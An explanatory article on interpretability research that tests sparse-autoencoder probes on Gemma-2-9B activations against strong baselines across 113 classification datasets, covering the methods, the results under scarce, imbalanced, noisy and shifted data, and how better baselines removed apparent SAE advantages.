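# Testing sparse autoencoders against strong baselines on hard sparse-probing tasks

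## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the question the test asks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for breaking a language model's internal state into parts a person can interpret, but classifiers trained on those parts rarely beat ordinary classifiers trained on the raw internal state. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two on 113 datasets and found no consistent gain from SAEs, even when the training data were scarce, imbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data.

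### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-9B, the Google model used for the paper's main results, this vector has roughly 3,500 entries. A single entry is usually hard for a person to interpret. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts lie along overlapping directions and each entry contributes to many of them.

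An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on a large stock of these activations. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a much longer vector $f$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{a}$ from $f$. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

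Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero (newer variants also zero out small positive ones). Each entry of $f$ is a latent. Every latent $f_i$ has its own column $d_i$ in the decoder matrix, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, $\hat{a} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$, in which most of the amounts $f_i$ are zero. They are zero because training minimises two things at once:

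$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The term $S(f)$ penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the standard design, $S(f)$ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents. Width is the number of latents in an SAE, and L0 is the average number that are nonzero on a token. One SAE in the 2025 paper has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114, so on average fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a token.

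Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, and some seem to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that is active mostly on apostrophes and, more weakly, on other punctuation. But the loss has no term that requires this. Suppose a model has one direction for "dog" and another for "golden retriever". An SAE could use two latents on every text about retrievers, or a single retriever latent could carry both directions while the dog latent stays at zero. The second arrangement reconstructs the activation just as well with less activity, so its loss is lower, but the dog latent no longer detects every text about dogs. Researchers call this absorption. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against treating an inactive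 latent as evidence that the information is absent.

Researchers can't check latents against a list of the model's true concepts, because no such list exists. They can name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, but the name can be misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated one neuron most strongly came from German words beginning "Schönhe", but the neuron also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

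Researchers can measure what share of the true directions an SAE recovers only on synthetic data, because the true directions in a real model are unknown. In one synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, with 128 known directions, an SAE that kept the 20 largest latents recovered 98.4% of the directions, and one that kept the 50 largest recovered 23.4%.

### Probes and AUC

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one for spam, a researcher collects texts with labels (1 for spam, 0 for the rest), runs the language model on them, saves the activations from one layer and fits the classifier to those vectors. The usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each entry of the activation a weight, adds up the weighted entries and a constant $c$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

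$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + c)}}$$

If an activation has only two entries, 1.5 and 1, and the probe has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, the total is 2 and the probability of spam is 0.88. A probe like this that uses every dimension of the raw activation is called a dense linear probe, and it is the main baseline that an SAE has to outperform.

Kantamneni and colleagues score probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three spam texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary texts score 0.6 and 0.2. The spam text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one ordinary text (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "spam" and "not spam", which makes it convenient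 for comparing methods.

Probes can also be sparse. To find out where a model represents a concept, Gurnee and colleagues restricted a linear probe to at most $k$ neurons and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. They did this for over 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found concepts spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated features. For example, summing the activations of three such neurons picked out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as French text.

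Finding the best $k$ neurons by brute force is infeasible, so researchers usually score each neuron on its own and keep the $k$ highest-scoring ones. One score that Gurnee and colleagues list is the difference between a neuron's average values on positive and negative examples. The 2025 paper applies that score to SAE latents.

### The SAE probe, step by step

The recipe has four steps:

1. Run the language model on each training text and take the activation of the last token, where information from the whole preceding text can be present.
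2. Pass that activation through the SAE's encoder to get the latents.
3. Rank the latents by how much their average value differs between the two classes, and keep the top $k$.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those $k$ latents alone.

Write $z_i(x)$ for the value of latent $i$ on text $x$, $P$ for the set of positive training texts and $N$ for the set of negative ones. Each latent then gets the score

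$$s_i = \left| \frac{\sum_{x \in P} z_i(x)}{|P|} - \frac{\sum_{x \in N} z_i(x)}{|N|} \right|$$

and the $k$ latents with the highest scores survive step 3.

Here is the formula at work on three invented latents, with four spam texts and four ordinary ones.

| Latent | Values on spam | Values on ordinary texts | Means | Absolute difference | AUC of this latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 and 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
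| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 0 and 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 (with a negative weight) |
| C | 30, 12, 26, 20 | 24, 10, 28, 14 | 22 and 19 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

With $k = 2$, the probe keeps C and A. Latent B is active only on ordinary texts, so it is just as informative as A, and the absolute value in the formula lets latents like it qualify. The probe still drops B because C has much larger values, so C's averages differ by 3 even though it separates the two kinds of text only loosely.

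Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, reuse the formula and point out this weakness. A variant in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) first divides each latent by its average nonzero value. The scores then become 1.06 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.15 for C, so the right pair is kept. Tyagi and Heimersheim report that, in the 2025 paper's experiments, normalising helped when $k$ was below 32 and the plain formula sufficed above that. The 2025 paper uses $k = 16$ for probes that a person can read through and that might overfit less, and $k = 128$ for performance, so the flaw matters only for the smaller probes.

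Step 4 uses L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, which fits the guess that only a few latents matter for any one concept. The dense probes use L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights and shrinks them all without setting any to zero.

### Why such a probe might win

With plentiful, clean data it probably should not. Write the activation as its reconstruction plus an error, $a = \hat{a} + e$. The total that a dense probe computes is then

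$$w \cdot a = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

A dense probe thus uses every latent and the reconstruction error $e$, while an SAE probe uses only $k$ of the latents and has no access to $e$. In an early post on the project, Kantamneni and Engels reasoned that a standard linear probe should therefore always do at least as well as an SAE probe on data like its training data. They called this the naive view. It is a sound default expectation but not guaranteed, because the encoder sets some latents to zero, which lets an SAE probe draw boundaries that no linear probe can.

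Difficult data make a sparse probe more competitive with a dense one. Even with 1,024 labelled texts, the most the paper uses for training, a dense probe with some 3,500 weights can in general fit any set of labels, including wrong ones, unless regularisation prevents it. A probe on 16 latents has only 17 adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit every possible labelling. If one of those latents tracks grammatical sentences and the task is to identify them, the probe has little to rely on besides that latent, even when a few labels are flipped. The same reasoning applies to small training sets, where many different dense probes fit equally well and most of them are wrong.

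An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. The hypothesis was that a short list of meaningful latents provides a good inductive bias, and that in hard conditions its benefit outweighs the loss of the information the encoder discards.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, the ranking in step 3 uses the same labels as the fit, and with a handful of texts and up to a million latents, some latents will separate the classes by luck. Second, the bias helps only if the SAE has one or a few latents close to the concept. If it has none, limiting the probe to a few latents makes it worse.

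### Why test on a practical task

Most earlier work judged SAEs by reconstruction loss, or by how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. These measures are easy to compute and optimise, but Kantamneni and colleagues argue that they may not reflect how well an SAE helps people understand the network, which is the actual aim. They also argue that a tool that does help should improve results on some real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing because people already use it, for instance to detect models with planted hidden behaviour, and because the argument above suggests that SAEs have a fair chance of beating the baselines.

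Later evidence supports their distrust of reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, so they could compare SAE latents with the true directions. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of their latents, had the best latents but reconstructed poorly. Another design improved its reconstruction without learning the true directions. The pattern is similar but weaker on real models. Matryoshka SAEs rank first on five of the eight metrics in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, although they do slightly worse on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

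A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that even an ideal SAE, with every latent a genuine concept of the model, might lose to baseline probes. The model may have no single direction for "this headline ran on the front page", in which case a dense probe can combine many weak clues but a probe on 16 latents cannot. The paper acknowledges a version of this: a basis of true concepts might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. A loss is therefore evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that someone has already named, but much weaker evidence against using them to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

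When the paper came out in February 2025, there was little evidence for or against the practical usefulness of SAEs. The paper identified three cases in which they had helped: removing bias from a classifier, finding flaws in a model of human preferences, and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each was a single case study, and the comparison methods varied in rigour. In other work, SAE latents had done worse than plain neurons at separating geographic facts and worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons, and a very recent study had found SAEs uncompetitive for steering a model's output.

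Earlier reports on probing favoured sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Anthropic described a slight advantage on one dataset, and Gallifant and colleagues reported wins on safety-related datasets, though only against probes that used a single token. A win on one dataset is weak evidence that a method works in general, because with enough datasets to choose from, researchers can find one that favours either method.

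## Running the comparison: 113 datasets, four hard conditions and the results

In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues simulate a practitioner who has a labelled dataset and must choose among several standard classifiers without seeing the test labels. They measure how much the practitioner gains when SAE probes are added to the options.

### The datasets and the competing methods

The task in every dataset is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets hold at least 100 examples, with an average of 1,945. Some tasks are hard and others are close to trivial, such as spotting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The paper lists scores for 46 of the datasets, and on 14 of those a dense linear probe reaches an AUC of at least 0.999.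 No SAE probe can noticeably improve on that score, so the harder conditions matter partly because they leave room for a difference.

The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and kept the last token's activation at layer 20. They picked that layer because the baselines did best there, which if anything favours the baselines, since SAE probes might do better at some other layer. They trained five baseline methods on the raw activations:

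- logistic regression with L2 regularisation, which is the dense linear probe;
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activations to at most 100 directions along which they vary most;
- k-nearest neighbours, which scores a text by the labels of the most similar training activations;
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, here a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

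For each method, the researchers tried ten hyperparameter settings (choices fixed before training, such as regularisation strength) and kept the one with the highest AUC on validation data. With more than 128 training examples, they held back a fifth for validation. With fewer, they used cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data in each of several rounds, except that with only two or three examples they had to use the training score. They tuned the SAE probes in the same way but used only logistic regression for them.

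Using 1,024 training examples per dataset, the researchers first tested all the layer-20 SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models. Width made almost no difference, but a higher L0 helped. AUC also rose on nearly every dataset as they increased $k$, the number of latents the probe could use. So at least with plentiful data, SAE probes get better as they get less sparse. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw something similar on spam, where an SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408.

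For the main runs, Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents). They built two probes on each SAE, one with $k = 16$ and one with $k = 128$, for six in total.

### The quiver of arrows

The paper's name for its comparison is the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods a practitioner has, and SAE probes are new arrows. Given a set of methods $P$, the practitioner picks the one with the highest validation score:

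$$p^*(P) = \underset{p \in P}{\arg\max}\ \text{AUC}^{\text{val}}_p$$

Write $B$ for the five baselines and $S$ for the SAE probes. The value of adding SAE probes on one dataset is the difference between two test scores:

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(B \cup S)} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{p^*(B)}$$

If a baseline has the highest validation score, $\Delta$ is zero. Otherwise it can be positive or negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.86 on validation data and 0.85 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.87 and 0.83. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe because of its higher validation score and loses 0.02 in test score.

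It would be simpler to keep whichever method has the higher test score, but that rewards luck. Take two methods with the same true AUC of 0.80, and suppose the limited size of the test set adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score. The larger of the two scores is then, on average,

$$0.80 + \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.811$$

Someone who must commit to one method before seeing the test scores gets 0.80 on average, whichever method that is. The problem grows with the number of options. The best of six equally good SAE probes would average about 0.825, so a researcher who compared it with a single baseline would report a gain of 0.025 where none exists. (Real probes trained on the same data make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller.)

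The design still has biases both for and against SAE probes. When methods tie on validation data, the rule picks an SAE probe. The researchers also chose the L0 and $k$ using average test AUC on these same datasets, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data and which should favor the SAE probes. But including six SAE probes gives six extra chances for one to score well on validation data by luck and displace a better baseline. This last bias does not explain the negative result, because SAE probes also lose on average when the researchers skip the selection step and compare test scores directly.

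### Results in the five conditions

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Test data | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes, up to 1,024 examples | Ordinary | Quiver | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Ordinary | Quiver | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Same share as in training | Quiver | No average gain at any share |
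| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | Correct labels | Head-to-head | No average gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | 300 altered examples each | Head-to-head | Often worse |

In the standard condition, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, so $\Delta$ is zero on the other 99. The average over all 113 is slightly negative, which means that choosing the SAE probe on those 14 datasets lowered performance on balance. The researchers expected roughly this result with plentiful, clean data.

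Scarce data should have suited SAE probes, but the practitioner did no better on average with them available. With only a few examples, most methods reach a perfect validation score, and the tie rule usually selects an SAE probe. The result is more informative because the practitioner often did use an SAE probe. If ties had gone to the baselines, $\Delta$ would have been zero on most datasets by construction.

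Under class imbalance, SAE probes won the validation round more often as the imbalance grew, but again this did not raise the average. Even the most extreme setting, with one class at 5%, is mild compared with searching for rare misbehaviour in an AI system. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested much greater imbalance, training 13 types of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples alongside 1,750 negative ones for spam or 340 for a test of honesty. For the five best probes, keeping all the negatives raised AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. That gain comes from using more of the available data rather than from sparsity.

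SAE probes did behave differently on spam. When the researchers added positive examples written by another language model, SAE probes kept improving even at ten or twenty times the original number of positive examples. Probes in general got worse at that point, perhaps because they had begun to learn the style of the synthetic messages.

### Why two conditions need a head-to-head comparison

The quiver works only if the validation data resemble the test data, and flipped labels break that assumption. With balanced classes, if a random fraction $f$ of the validation labels is wrong, a method with a true AUC of $A$ has an expected validation AUC of

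$$0.5 + (1 - 2f)(A - 0.5)$$

At $f = 0.4$, a real difference of 0.02 between two methods shrinks to 0.004, which is easily lost in random variation, and at $f = 0.5$ it disappears. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that a practitioner who couldn't tell which method was better would use the one that had worked best elsewhere. They therefore compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the narrowest SAE. The SAE probe had the higher test AUC in many cases, but not on average, and it did poorly as the noise increased.

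By contrast, the interpretability company Goodfire built a detector of personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten and reports that its SAE probes outperformed other methods under label noise and on non-English text. This is consistent with the average over 113 datasets, since SAE probes did best on some of those too. It suggests that an SAE probe might be worth trying for a practitioner with one specific task.

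Covariate shift raises the same difficulty, because validation examples drawn from the training distribution cannot show how well a method copes with the change. The eight shifted test sets came from three kinds of alteration:

- For three tasks about phrases ("living room", "social security" and "control group"), the researchers changed the language of the texts.
- For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the form of the names or substituted cartoon characters.
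- For grammaticality and logical entailment, they used existing test sets designed as extreme versions of the originals.

The researchers compared logistic regression with a probe on the 131,000-latent SAE that has an L0 of 114, because the website Neuronpedia has descriptions of its latents. Logistic regression generalised better overall. The size of the SAE probe's loss is less certain than the results on 113 datasets, because this test used only eight datasets and the researchers made several of the alterations themselves. However, they investigated the cause more thoroughly in this condition than in the others.

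### The "living room" latent

They considered two explanations. The SAE probes might use latents that track spurious correlations, which predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the concept. Or the latents might be relevant but fail to respond to the altered texts.

To test for spurious latents, the researchers took three tasks on which the SAE probes had generalised badly. They selected the top eight latents for each task and had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe what activates each one. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to mark down latents that the shift would make misleading. If spurious latents were the main problem, a probe on the top-ranked latent alone should generalise much better than a probe on all eight.

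Pruning from eight latents to one raised AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. On the third task, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports that AUC "increases" by 0.077. This is almost certainly an error for "decreases", because the paper then concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists it as the one dataset where pruning failed.

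These gains are small compared with the loss they were meant to repair. The top-ranked latent on the "living room" task, number 122774, is described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". By itself, it has an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences but only 0.64 on the French versions. The researchers had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each translation. The latent was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one.

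So the latent is relevant to the task, and its description is accurate but incomplete. The latent detects an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, which the description doesn't mention. Of the eight latents, o1 had also ranked last the one with the highest AUC on the French texts (0.65), whose description was about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment. The researchers did not establish whether that description is wrong or whether the latent responds to an incidental feature of the test set.

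### A second model and newer SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the standard, scarce, imbalanced and noisy conditions on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. SAE probes again brought no average improvement, although they did well on a few datasets in a way the researchers had not seen with Gemma. This test is weaker than the first because it used a single SAE with an L0 of 55, and in the Gemma runs, SAEs with a low L0 had made worse probes.

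The SAEs might also have been too primitive. To check, the researchers compared eight SAE designs, from the original of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, all of equal width and trained on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They averaged each SAE's test AUC over the datasets and kept the best-scoring L0 for each design. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was much smaller than the scatter and was not statistically significant.

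A later design fits the same pattern. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) apply a learned linear transformation to the activation before it reaches the latents, and choose latents by how well their directions match the result. On SAEBench's 36 probing tasks, their SAEs beat the existing ones they tested. On the 113 datasets, the improvement was only marginal, and at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B an older Matryoshka SAE did better when both had 32,000 latents and an L0 of 40. They write that improved SAEs "have addressed these objections", meaning the negative findings of 2025. Their results don't support this, because they reran only the standard condition and the gains they report on these datasets are over other SAEs.

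### Tests with known concepts

One defence of SAEs is that their poor results may come from the assumption that language models store concepts as directions, which could be false. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this using synthetic activations in which every concept is a direction by construction. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Dense logistic regression probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs, of the Matryoshka type, peaked at about 0.88.

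The gap overstates the difference between the two kinds of probe. The dense probes learned from labels, whereas the SAE score comes from matching each latent to the true direction it most resembles and counting any nonzero value as a detection. A probe that combined 16 or 128 latents could do better. The SAEs were also deliberately limited to 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, because SAEs for real models probably have fewer latents than the model has concepts. Still, a false assumption can't explain the imperfect detectors here, because the assumption behind SAEs was true in this experiment.

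Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, traced a similar failure mainly to the directions that the SAE learned. They simulated activations that mix more concepts than there are dimensions, and tested on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. Given the true directions, an iterative algorithm that solved for the active concepts separately on each input classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, so the activations did contain the necessary information. Given the SAE's learned directions instead, the same algorithm did little better than the SAE's own encoder.

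Linear probes had trouble with the new combinations too. With up to 500 concepts, a method that learned its own directions and then used the iterative algorithm was more accurate than the probes (0.92 versus 0.83). With many more concepts, it could no longer learn good directions and was less accurate than the probes. So sparse methods can in principle generalise better than a dense probe, but nobody has yet shown how to learn the directions at the scale of a real language model.

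The differences were much smaller on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B activations from eight SAEBench text-classification datasets, with test texts similar to the training texts. The SAE averaged 94.63% accuracy, the dense linear probe 95.62% and the iterative method 95.79%.

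## Checking a win: how stronger baselines removed apparent advantages

A few months before their paper came out, Kantamneni and Engels thought that SAE probes worked. Their post "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" recommended the probes for scarce or badly labelled data. It now opens with a note withdrawing this advice. They had found several apparent advantages for SAEs, but most shrank or vanished when they looked harder for a good baseline to compare them with.

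### Wins that a practitioner can't predict

In the original post, Subhash and Josh tested over 60 datasets. An SAE probe beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were flipped, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets. At higher noise levels, it did so on more than 60%.

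A method that wins 35% of the time can still be worth having if the practitioner knows when to use it. Suppose SAE probes are better on a share $w$ of tasks and worse on the rest, always by the same margin $m$. Suppose also that validation data identify the better method with probability $r$. Compared with someone who always uses the baseline, a practitioner who follows the validation data gains on average

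$$m\,[\,w r - (1-w)(1-r)\,] = m\,[\,r - (1-w)\,]$$

With $w = 0.35$, the practitioner must use the validation data to pick the better method more than 65% of the time for adding the SAE probe to help. If the picks are no better than chance, adding it lowers performance by an average of $0.15m$ per task.

The SAE probes won most often with few examples or noisy labels, where validation scores barely differ between the methods. In their later post, Subhash and Josh say that they could not reliably use validation AUC to pick the better method on the very noisy datasets, and that the SAE probes' earlier wins were probably luck.

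The apparent advantages are consistent with chance. The original post scored each probe on 300 test examples. If half of those are positive and the true AUC is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.026, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are weak evidence of a real difference. The noise experiment had only one baseline, so two equally good methods would each win about half the time. A 60% win rate on 60 datasets is 36 wins, compared with the 30 expected by chance. The post reported larger margins at the highest noise levels, but when half the labels are flipped, any margin is due to chance.

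Selecting methods by their test results biased the comparison in both directions. In the scarce-data experiment, Subhash and Josh picked the best of five baselines by test score, which favoured the baselines. But they also picked their SAE, which had a million latents, because it beat the baselines most often on test data.

### Combining all the tokens in a text

In 2024, Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token, whereas the main 2025 experiments used only the last one. The team used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value in the text. Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

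The full write-up is in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. The team trained its classifiers on synthetic data and tested them on several held-out sets. It also trained some SAEs on extra biology text to get better biology latents. SAEs from public collections would not normally have that advantage.

Anthropic also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each dimension. Max-pooling suits latents much better than raw dimensions, so the comparison was less fair than it seems. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether something appeared anywhere in the text, and how strongly. In a raw dimension, low values can matter as much as high ones.

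Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and represents a concept as the first entry minus the second. One text has two tokens, with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). The concept is strongly present on the first token, where the difference is 3. Another text has tokens with activations (3, 3) and (0, 0), so the difference is zero on both. Max-pooling each dimension across tokens turns both texts into (3, 3), so no probe on the pooled activations can tell them apart. A latent that computed the difference on each token and replaced negative values with zero would have a maximum of 3 on the first text and 0 on the second.

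*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found the same asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Max-pooling substantially improved the SAE probes but made the raw probes worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that can combine tokens without mixing up their dimensions. Write $a_t$ for the activation of token $t$. The attention-pooled probe computes

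$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot a_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot a_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot a_s}}$$

Training sets two vectors, $v$ and $q$. The product $v \cdot a_t$ measures the property on each token, and $q$ determines each token's weight. The weights add up to 1. With both vectors set to (1, −1), the first text in the example scores almost 3 and the second scores 0.

When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets in this experiment. Max-pooled SAE probes with 128 latents won on 19.6% against the same last-token baseline. When the researchers added the attention-pooled probe to the baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions on both sides, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

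These percentages come from very few wins. Kantamneni and colleagues write that they used 60 random datasets, but their results table has 46 rows, and the three rates correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The better baseline removed five wins. The drop is credible because the datasets were the same each time, but the rates could easily differ on another sample.

The test AUCs on individual tasks are more informative. The SAE column below shows the result for whichever of several pooled SAE probes scored highest on the test data, which slightly overstates SAE performance.

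| Task | Last-token logistic regression | Best pooled SAE probe | Attention-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets expressing happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Medical texts on digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| People who are politicians | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.954 |

On the first three tasks, the pooled SAE probe clearly beats the last-token baseline, but the attention-pooled probe does about as well or better. Most of the SAE probe's apparent advantage on these tasks came from using the whole text. The SAE probe keeps a lead on digestive diseases. On politicians, both kinds of pooling do worse than the last token alone, so a practitioner needs both pooled and last-token probes to choose from.

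### Finding mistakes in datasets

Subhash and Josh had been most excited about using SAEs to find faults in datasets. One example was CoLA, a widely cited collection of sentences that linguists have judged grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent that was active mainly on ungrammatical text distinguished the two classes with an AUC of 0.76. The sentences that activated it most among those CoLA labels grammatical included "He will can go".

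To check the labels, the researchers asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences. The majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators had earlier found 13% disagreement when they checked with human speakers. The share of labels that are wrong about grammar is probably below 25%, because the prompt in the original post also required correct punctuation, such as a full stop. The researchers added this requirement after the models accepted sentences without full stops under a simpler prompt, and they note that the results are sensitive to the wording.

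A logistic regression probe exposed the same problem. The researchers ranked the sentences that CoLA labels grammatical by the probability the probe gave that each was ungrammatical. The top five included "In front of them happen" and one sentence that the latent had also picked out. The panel judged every sentence on both lists ungrammatical.

The second case was a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about writing style.

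Neel Nanda, the paper's senior author, suggested looking for this with an ordinary probe. The researchers applied the logistic regression classifier to 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation.

SAEs still made the work considerably easier, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions and example texts for the latents, whereas the researchers had to devise the check for logistic regression themselves. But the description of the punctuation latent was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so someone who read only that would have missed the flaw.

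A probe on raw activations also gives a single score, which can hide a spurious pattern that is only the second or third most important. An SAE probe lets a researcher inspect each latent separately. The researchers did this and found one latent that separated three news-topic datasets by text length, with AUCs of about 0.99. They did not test whether an ordinary probe would have revealed this too.

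### The score on the mislabelled sentences

On CoLA, SAE latents still seemed to have one advantage over logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier that used only the grammar latent. They tested all three on the sentences where the panel disagreed with CoLA's labels. The single latent did best and logistic regression did worst, by a considerable margin. The original post had explained a similar result by saying that a single latent cannot overfit to wrong labels.

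However, this test penalises classifiers for agreeing with the labels they were trained on. Each sentence has two possible labels, and the subset contains only sentences where the panel's label differs from CoLA's, so a classifier's accuracy is the share of sentences on which it contradicts CoLA. A classifier that always agreed with CoLA would score zero, and random guessing would score about 50%. The three classifiers also rank as one would expect from how flexibly each can fit its training labels.

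Results on the full test set show the cost. Measured against the panel's answers, the three classifiers and the original labels all had about the same accuracy. The original labels agree with the panel on 75% of sentences. Write $A$ for a classifier's accuracy on those sentences and $D$ for its accuracy on the other 25%. Then

$$0.75A + 0.25D \approx 0.75$$

A latent that got half of the mislabelled sentences right would have $D = 0.5$ and $A \approx 0.83$, while the original labels have $D = 0$ and $A = 1$. The latent's losses on the other sentences would cancel out its gains on the mislabelled ones.

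The latent could still help someone find labels to recheck, because its mistakes differ from those in CoLA's labels. A fair test of this use would have each method flag the same number of suspicious labels and count how many are wrong.

### Positive results and their baselines

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported larger advantages for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They tested Gemma 2 models on detecting harmful prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent over all tokens, set each sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted logistic regression to the full set of up to 131,000 latents. On toxicity, these probes reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on raw activations.

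The probes on raw activations used only the last token, while the SAE probes used the whole text. An insult can occur anywhere in a message, so some of the gap between them may come from pooling across tokens. The other baseline also used the whole text, but it was a weighted word count without any activations. The study had no pooled probe on raw activations, so its results cannot separate the benefit of the SAE from the benefit of the extra tokens.

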